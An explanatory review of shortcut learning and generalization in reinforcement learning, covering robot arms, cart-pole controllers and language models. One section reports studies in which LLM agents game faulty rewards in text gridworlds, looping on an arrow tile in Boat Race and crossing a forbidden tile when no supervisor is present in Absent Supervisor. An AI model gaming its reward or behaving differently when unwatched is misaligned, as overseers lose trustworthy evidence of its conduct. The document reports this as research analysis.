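The recordings of the third object didn't include either combination used in the test. They still helped, apparently because the training data now included different tasks recorded from the same viewpoint. A designer may therefore not need to record every combination of task and viewpoint. But each condition had only ten trials, and part of the improvement may have come from the extra training data.

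Backgrounds can mislead too. In another test, one dataset showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth from the left camera, and the other showed a watermelon without a tablecloth from the right. Digitally swapping the objects between the scenes made π₀ less likely to follow the misleading cues. Because the tablecloth and camera always changed together, the test doesn't show which of them π₀ relied on.

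These small experiments make the explanation for the spoon and coke failure more plausible but don't prove it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues policies rely on after training on the full collection.

### Language models that learn which behaviour to show

A language model has many abilities before its developers train it on a chosen set of tasks. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how this later training could improve the model's performance on those tasks and worsen it on others. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study that flaw.

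In the proposed mechanism, the model is a mixture of policies, each able to behave differently on different kinds of input. Reinforcement learning may change how often the model uses each policy without changing the policies themselves. To test this, the researchers trained a model on example responses from several policies, so that it behaved approximately like a mixture of them. They then applied reinforcement learning to one kind of input.

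In the clearest experiment, the model received the same questions marked with one of two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with either tag reduced performance on questions with the other tag to zero.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model uses policy P half the time and policy Q the other half. P answers correctly only when tag A is present, and Q only when tag B is present, so the model gets 50% of the questions right with either tag. Training on tag A rewards P but not Q. Once the model always uses P, it gets 100% right with tag A and 0% with tag B.

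Now suppose the model starts with 45% P, 45% Q and 10% G, a third policy that answers correctly with both tags. Training on tag A eliminates Q but doesn't favour either P or G, because both always earn the reward. If the ratio of P to G stays the same, the model ends up using G about 18% of the time, and its score with tag B falls from 55% to 18%. Training on both tags equally would favour G, since P and Q would each be right only half the time.

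According to the paper, its construction is deliberately simple and may not closely resemble natural failures. The experiment is good evidence that training can hide an ability the model already had, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models. The paper also uses the method to illustrate failures caused by changes in the tasks a model faces and in when it is used.

### Reward hacking in text grids

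Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid environments designed in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour. Some have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompts showed the grid and listed the four possible moves but didn't state the objective.

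In an environment called Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track and rewards it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The agent can also collect rewards by stepping on and off one arrow tile. GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to do the same.

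| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, not told the goal | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, not told the goal | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not told the goal | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | About 22 | About 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct did considerably better when it was told the goal, so its low score was partly due to the lack of instructions. Even with the goal, it did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without instructions.

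Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, so they settle on it before trying anything better. The numbers in the table also suggest a second explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned almost the highest possible hidden reward but an observed reward of only 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. Even if the models had tried laps, training would therefore have favored them only slightly.

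Another environment, Absent Supervisor, offers a short route across a tile that the agent should avoid. The observed reward penalises crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present. After training, the largest Qwen2.5 model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, though the researchers stopped the run before it had fully converged. Its hidden reward before training was −62.5, so training improved the behaviour the designer cared about but also created a gap between the two rewards.

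Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves, and rewarding more varied output, but none of these changes removed the gap. Prompting it to explore only delayed the unsafe strategy. When no supervisor is present, the short route earns more observed reward than the safe one, so a model that explored both would still learn to take the short one. As with the flipped Lego block, fixing the problem requires a better reward rather than more varied experience.

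The two other training environments had no hidden reward. In Distributional Shift, the agent has to get around lava whose position can vary. Untrained models often failed. In at least one case, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column and walked into the lava, which is a lack of skill, not a shortcut. Training improved performance at all four model sizes, and validation scores stayed close to training scores. This is evidence of robustness only if the validation layouts differed from the training layouts.

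In Island Navigation, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently treating it as the goal because both end the episode. Each step loses one point, so an early death also scored better than a long, unsuccessful search. One of three training runs with the 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal. The reward matched what the designer wanted, but the models rarely or never encountered the better outcome during training.

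### Where the comparison with the cart-pole fails

The table compares the main cases. Boat Race is included as a contrast, because its failure doesn't depend on a change of conditions.

| Case | What was narrow in training | What the policy relied on | What exposed the failure | Effect of more variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from c | The starting state | The practised path, or the cart's velocity in place of the pole's | A leaning pole or moving cart at the start | No controlled measurement |
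| CoinRun | The coin's position | Moving right | A coin elsewhere | Large improvement with 2% random coins |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese's position | The upper right corner | Cheese elsewhere | Location remained a cue until the region was quite large |
| Keys and Chests | The ratio of keys to chests | Collecting keys | More keys than chests | Not tested |
| Robot arm | One camera for each task | The viewpoint | Swapped cameras | No shortcut seen after adding a third object recorded from both |
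| Language model with two tags | One formatting tag | The tag | The other tag | Training on both should help, if the mixture includes a general policy |
| Boat Race | No relevant restriction; the reward is faulty | Repeated steps onto an arrow tile | Visible in training | Unlikely to help without a different reward |

A fixed start limits which states a policy visits, whereas a fixed coin position makes two features coincide in states the policy visits often. This difference affects how much new experience the policy needs. A CoinRun agent can already reach most parts of a level, so a few displaced coins can teach it where to go. A cart-pole policy trained from c may never have controlled a fast-moving cart far from the middle. If 2% of its episodes began in such states, they would show that the cart's motion matters but might not provide enough practice to learn the right response. The 2%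 result from CoinRun therefore can't be used to estimate how many varied starts the cart-pole policy needs.

The rule that uses the cart's velocity in place of the pole's is closer to the CoinRun case. The policy observes both velocities throughout training, so a small number of starting states that break the correlation between them could be enough to prevent this shortcut.

The robot policies also differ from the cart-pole policy in that they learn from a fixed set of recordings. They can't explore unfamiliar states through random actions, so someone has to record new demonstrations or alter the existing ones to cover those states.

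Language models differ from control policies most in what they can do before training begins. A cart-pole network usually starts with random weights, and it responds poorly far from c because it never learned good responses there. In the two-tag experiment, training a language model on one tag removed correct answers it had previously given under the other. Earlier training can also help, as it probably did when Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being asked to.

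## What widens a policy's competence, and how to test for shortcuts

To help a control policy work away from the path it practised in training, a designer can change where episodes begin or disturb the system during an episode. Both methods have worked on pole balancers or simulated robots, and both have drawbacks. A perfect training score can't show whether they worked, so the designer also needs tests that break the regularities a shortcut could rely on.

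### Wider starting states

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies for simulated robots that swim, hop and walk. They first used standard benchmark tasks, in which episodes begin from a very narrow range of states. The policies scored about as well as published neural networks but worked only near the states they usually visited in training. A small push could make the walking robot fall, and it couldn't get up. If the swimming robot's heading changed, it couldn't return to its original heading.

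The researchers then started some of the walker's episodes with the robot lying on the ground and gave the swimmer a random initial heading. They removed the rules that ended episodes early, because a robot that starts on the ground needs time to stand up. They also adjusted the rewards, for example by penalising a wrong heading, and made some robots heavier or weaker. The new policies learned to get up or turn before moving forward.

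Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the policies with disturbances that were absent from training. They pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees. The policies trained from diverse starts were the most robust, measured by how far the robots travelled. For the walker and hopper, the comparison included policies trained from narrow starts without early stopping, so removing early stopping doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The changes to rewards and physics still make it hard to say how much of the new behaviour came from the starts.

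A wider range of starting states makes learning harder. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared narrow and broad ranges for simulated robots, including a four-legged one. The broader ranges produced more robust policies, but the policies needed more experience to learn and earned less reward during training.

The order in which training introduces new starting states can also matter. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) changed the distribution of starting states at every training iteration. In two simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained from a fixed, uniform distribution reached the goal only about 10% of the time in the ring task and 2% in the key task, and never from the more distant starts. Policies trained with the changing distributions succeeded from many of those distant starts. A designer may therefore need to add difficult starts gradually.

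### Exploring before the episode begins

Sometimes a designer can't place a system directly in a chosen state. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, describe a method called Explore-Go that reaches varied starts by acting from the usual ones. Each training episode has four steps:

1. The program draws a number k between 0 and a chosen maximum.
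2. An exploration policy, which ignores the task's reward and looks for unfamiliar states, acts for k steps.
3. The main policy takes over and treats the state it finds as the start of the episode.
4. Training uses only the experience collected after the takeover.

Exploring first can remove a shortcut. In one small task, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each end has its own background colour, so a policy can choose the right move from the colour alone. If the agent explores first, it sees every position with every colour, so the colour no longer predicts the right move. An ordinary PPO agent learned all four training cases perfectly but failed with a new colour, while an agent trained with Explore-Go generalised much better.

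The researchers also used Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms in which the doorways and goal can move. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others that the agents could not have reached by exploring during training. Explore-Go improved test performance for DQN and PPO. It also helped in a first-person maze where the agent couldn't see the whole state.

DQN agents that kept exploring throughout training visited more states than those using Explore-Go, but generalised worse and estimated future reward less accurately. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to practise from a new state long enough to learn what works there, because a brief visit can leave it with a wrong estimate of that state's value. Their experiments support this explanation but don't fully separate the effect of accurate estimates from that of varied data.

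Explore-Go discards all the steps taken while exploring, and with PPO it requires training a second policy to explore. The comparisons counted the discarded steps, so the improvement didn't come from extra experience. An earlier version, *Explore-Go* (2024), had mixed results on the Procgen games, possibly because the exploration phase didn't reach interesting new starting states.

On the cart-pole, exploration by random pushes from c would have to be short, because even a pole that starts upright usually falls after about 20 pushes. It could still expose the rule that responds only to the pole. If exploration ends with the pole leaning 0.1 rad, and the pole has leaned mostly in that direction, the equations in the worked example give a later cart drift of at least 0.245 m/s. The cart would then leave the track just before step 500. With a lean of 0.15 rad, the policy would lose much more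 reward. But such short exploration would almost never produce an upright pole on a fast cart far from the middle.

*Go-Explore* (2019) first searches for good action sequences in a deterministic game. Its second phase, called robustification, uses these memorised sequences to train a policy that chooses actions based on the state.

### Noise while the controller runs

Any simulator simplifies the real system, which can introduce misleading features. In *Robust Non-Linear Control through Neuroevolution*, Gomez and Miikkulainen (2002) point out that a controller relying on these features will fail on the real machine. They describe a method by the robotics researcher Jakobi that adds noise to the features a task requires and randomises the irrelevant ones so that a controller can't depend on them. This method would suit the robot arms that relied on camera angle. It doesn't directly solve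 the cart problem, because a good pole balancer needs the cart's velocity, so training has to vary how that velocity relates to the pole's.

Gomez and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains*, tested two kinds of noise on a cart with a 1 m pole and a 0.1 m pole. They used the standard equations of motion as a stand-in for a real machine and evolved controllers in an imperfect copy:

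1. They recorded 500 examples of how the system responded to a force, and trained a neural network to predict the next state. They saved five versions of this network with different amounts of error.
2. They evolved controllers in each version until one balanced both poles for 100,000 steps. Every trial began with the cart in the middle and the long pole leaning 4.5 degrees.
3. They ran each successful controller once, without noise, in the original equations from the same start.

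Without noise in step 2, every controller failed within 50 steps of the transfer. Sensor noise, which changes what the controller observes but not the real state, produced only two successful transfers in 300 runs. Trajectory noise, which slightly changes the state itself after every step, worked much better. With 1.2% noise and the most accurate model, 91% of controllers transferred successfully.

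Gomez and Miikkulainen attribute the difference to the states the controllers had to handle. Sensor noise favoured controllers that quickly steadied the poles in the model, but the same actions could make the original system unstable. Trajectory noise moved the poles off their expected path, so a controller had to recover from many deviations during its 100,000 steps.

The controllers also worked from new starts, although training had used only one. The researchers tested the successful controllers from 625 starts, with the cart up to 1.94 m from the middle and moving at up to about 1.2 m/s. Controllers evolved with more trajectory noise generally succeeded from more starts, and one evolved with 1.0% noise succeeded from 353. This is good evidence that varied starts aren't the only way to widen a policy's competence. But the test couldn't compare these controllers with ones evolved without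 noise, because none of those had transferred.

The type of noise should matter for the cart-pole's velocity shortcut too. A random push changes the cart's and pole's velocities in their usual ratio, so it weakens the correlation between them only through the lean it causes. Trajectory noise changes each state variable separately, so it breaks the correlation directly.

Designers have to find a suitable noise level by experiment. Too little noise leaves a controller dependent on unrealistically accurate sensors and motors, while too much can amplify an irrelevant signal that exists only in the simulator.

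### When training without noise worked better

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases where noise in training hurt performance. They built 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout by adding random changes to the probabilities of moving from one game state to another. Some changes allowed moves that the normal rules forbid. They compared agents trained and tested in a noisy game with agents trained in the original game and tested in the noisy one.

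The agents trained without noise did better in several variants, including one PacMan layout with randomly moving ghosts, at both noise levels. They also did better in versions where ghosts tended to follow the player and in some Pong and Breakout layouts, but worse on another PacMan layout with randomly moving ghosts.

To explain this, Bono and colleagues recorded which actions the agents had tried in each state. Agents trained without noise usually did better when both groups had explored mostly the same state-action pairs, and worse when their exploration differed more. The researchers also report positive rank correlations between this difference and the reward gap, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Given how they define the gap, a positive correlation would imply the opposite, so they probably reversed the gap's sign in the calculation.

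Noise is therefore most useful when it adds states or actions that training would otherwise miss. If the agent already sees them, noise may make learning harder. The ghosts and the opposing paddle could already move randomly in the original games, so the result doesn't show that a cart-pole policy can do without variation. Most of the agents also used tables with a separate value for each state and action, and their training lasted only 1,000 episodes.

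### Conditions that require different actions

Varying the training conditions can also create a task that no single policy can perform optimally. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes that in a benchmark for generalization, one policy should be optimal in every training and test condition. Changing only the starting state meets this requirement because the physics and rewards stay the same. The requirement may be violated if the physics changes in ways the policy can't observe.

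Suppose a cart-pole policy must balance a pole that may be 0.5 m or 2 m long, but doesn't observe the length. The pole leans right by 0.05 rad and is swinging back left at 0.2 rad/s. With no average push from the cart, the short pole would need about 0.28 rad/s to reach the vertical, so it would stop before getting there and fall right again. The long pole needs only 0.14 rad/s, so it would swing past. A controller that wants the pole to settle upright should push right for the short pole and left for the long one, even though all four observed numbers are the same.

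A designer can restore a single optimal policy by adding the pole's length to the inputs. Memory can also supply the length, because the same push changes the short pole's angular velocity by about 0.59 rad/s and the long pole's by only 0.15 rad/s. Domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics or appearance between episodes, often uses a network with memory for this reason. The 2019 paper cites one such network whose internal state came to encode the physical constants the researchers had varied.

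Variety can still help when no single policy is optimal everywhere. The same paper acknowledges that the policy with the best average result may be good enough for robustness. Gymnasium's reward also makes the pole-length problem easier because it doesn't require the best push at every moment. By the linear equations, the rule that pushes according to θ + 0.25θ' should keep either pole up, so it could earn the full score with both.

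Training a policy in more conditions can lower its performance in familiar ones, even when it does better overall. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), Mallak and Maalouf trained simulated cars to drive from images. Adding night driving to their rural daytime training raised success on urban roads in daylight from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered success in the original condition from 100% to 98.3%. Success on urban roads in the rain also fell, from 80.7% to 78.7%.

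### Testing from a grid of starts

A good test varies several state variables together. Mallak and Maalouf found that switching from rural to urban roads lowered success by about 31 percentage points, and so did switching from day to night. Making both changes together lowered it by only 29 points, but combining the switch from day to night with one from spring to summer lowered it by 81 points. Testing one change at a time wouldn't have revealed these combined effects.

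The same applies to the cart-pole, where displacing the cart without setting it moving doesn't expose the pole-only rule. With Gomez and Miikkulainen's ranges and a 20-second test, that rule would fail from all 500 starts, out of 625, in which the cart is moving. Even in the mildest of these, the cart would drift at about 0.45 m/s.

To score the test fairly, the designer needs to know which starts are recoverable. For a pole turning right, the linear equations and the strongest available push give a necessary condition:

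θ'² ≤ 29.3 × (0.209 − θ) − 15.8 × (0.209² − θ²)

A pole turning faster than this will pass the 12-degree limit whatever the controller does. This threshold is about 2.3 rad/s for an upright pole, but only 1.2 rad/s for one already leaning 0.15 rad in the direction it is turning. The same formula works for a pole turning left if you reverse the signs of both variables.

This condition ignores the cart, so the designer should also run a reference controller, such as the rule that uses all four variables. A start is recoverable if the reference controller survives from it, and unrecoverable if the start violates the condition. Other starts remain uncertain, because a different controller might succeed. The designer can then use the share of known recoverable starts from which the tested policy survives as the main score, and report the uncertain starts separately.

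The test starts should not be used in training or in choosing between trained policies. Adding random starts to the grid helps because the grid can miss a small region between its points. Even then, a policy that fails from 1% of starts has about a 5% chance of succeeding from 300 random starts in a row.

### Pushing the cart or tapping the pole

Disturbing the system mid-episode tests whether a policy can recover from states it doesn't normally reach. Gomez and Miikkulainen pushed the cart for two steps after every 5,000 steps, starting at 1 N and adding 1 N each time. Controllers evolved with the most trajectory noise withstood pushes of more than 5 N on average, over half the largest force they could apply.

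On Gymnasium's cart-pole, a 5 N push lasting two steps has the same effect as one ordinary push by the controller. A controller replaying a memorised sequence would drop the pole about 23 steps later. But the push wouldn't expose the other two faulty rules, because it changes the cart's and pole's velocities in the same ratio as the controller's own pushes. The rule that uses the cart's velocity would still respond correctly at first, and the rule that ignores the cart would recover without adding to the cart's drift.

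A tap on the pole is a better test because it breaks this relation. Suppose a tap leaves the cart's speed almost unchanged but sets an upright pole turning at 0.5 rad/s. According to the linear equations, the memorised sequence fails about 17 steps later and the cart-velocity rule after about 30. The pole-only rule rebalances the pole but leaves the cart drifting at 0.33 m/s, so the cart reaches the end of the track about 360 steps after the tap. To expose this failure in a 500-step episode, the tap has to come within roughly the first 140 steps. A controller using all four variables stops the drift and returns the cart to the middle.

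### Longer episodes and missing inputs

Running a policy for longer than it was trained for can reveal errors that grow slowly. A memorised sequence runs out of actions, and under the cart-velocity rule the pole falls before 500 steps, even from c. Slight reliance on the cart's velocity takes longer to show. If the cart supplies just 1% of the velocity response, an error takes about 100 seconds, or 5,000 steps, to grow fortyfold. But a long run from c can't test states that the policy never reaches. The pole-only rule might pass indefinitely if the cart doesn't drift, and Whitley and colleagues' worst network balanced the pole for 40 minutes but failed from nearly all the test starts.

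Removing one input at a time gives more direct evidence about what a policy uses. A tester can replace an input with a fixed value and check whether the policy's actions change in the same states. Replacing both cart variables doesn't change the actions of the pole-only rule. Replacing the pole's angular velocity doesn't change those of the cart-velocity rule, but replacing the cart's velocity removes the signal that rule uses to steady the pole. A memorised sequence ignores every input, although a network that uses exact states as labels for memorised actions could change its actions after any replacement.

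This test can give false alarms if all the states come from the practised path. With the published four-variable gains, a cart 5 cm from the middle contributes 0.05 to the weighted sum, while a lean of 0.01 rad contributes 0.26. Replacing the cart's position would therefore seldom change a push, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use it. Using states with the cart a metre from the middle would avoid this mistake.

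An input can also affect the actions in the wrong way. For example, the cart-velocity rule responds strongly to the cart's motion, but as if it were the pole's. The tester therefore has to check the direction of the response as well as its size.

### Proving that a policy works

Formal verification is meant to prove that a policy succeeds from every start in a region, rather than testing starts individually. One method is to find a set of states that the system can't leave once inside. If the set lies within the permitted limits, every start in it is safe.

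The pole-only rule gives a simple example. Let q = θ + 0.25θ', the quantity whose sign determines the push. In the linear equations with full-strength pushes,

θ' = 4(q − θ)

q' = 4q − 0.055θ − 3.66 when q is positive

For negative q, the last term becomes +3.66. Now take all the states in which both θ and q lie between −0.209 and 0.209:

1. If θ reaches 0.209, q is no larger, so θ' can't be positive and the angle can't increase further.
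2. If q reaches 0.209, q' is about −2.8, so q must decrease.
3. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the two lower limits.

The pole can therefore never leave this set or pass 12 degrees. The set contains about 38% of the recoverable combinations of angle and angular velocity, estimated from the formula for recoverable starts. The rule can also recover from some combinations outside the set. For example, if the pole is upright and turning at 2 rad/s, the rule pushes in the right direction until the pole stops at about 8.5 degrees.

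This proof doesn't cover the cart, which can still run off the track. A complete proof would need to account for the cart's limits, the small terms missing from the linear equations, and the 0.02 seconds between pushes.

Such a proof can't cover any useful range of starting leans for the memorised sequence, because small differences in the angle keep growing. For a rule that uses all four variables, it can cover a region around the middle, but not starts too close to the ends of the track.

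A neural network is harder to verify than this rule, because the proof has to cover the network's output throughout the region. Gomez and Miikkulainen suggested screening evolved controllers with existing stability analysis methods, so that only those that passed would run on a real machine. Screening would be most useful where a failed test could damage equipment.

The table compares the tests on the four cart-pole rules. The step counts are estimates from the linear equations.

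| Test | Memorised sequence | Cart velocity in place of pole velocity | Pole only | All four variables | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with leaning poles and moving carts | Fails quickly | Fails quickly | Fails from most starts with a moving cart | Passes, except near the ends of the track | Failures between the tested starts |
| 5 N push on the cart for two steps | Fails about 23 steps later | No clear new failure | Recovers | Recovers | Reliance on the usual ratio of the velocities |
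| Tap that turns the pole at 0.5 rad/s | Fails about 17 steps later | Fails about 30 steps later | Leaves the track about 360 steps later | Recovers | Slow drift, if the episode ends too soon |
| Longer episode from c | Runs out of actions | Fails before step 500 | May pass | Passes | Errors in states the path never reaches |
| Replacing one input at a time | No input matters | The pole's velocity doesn't matter | The cart's position and velocity don't matter | Position may seem unimportant near the middle | A response in the wrong direction |
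| Formal proof | Fails for any useful range of leans | Fails for any useful range of leans | Possible for the pole but not the cart | Possible for a region around the middle | Anything missing from the model or the stated goal |
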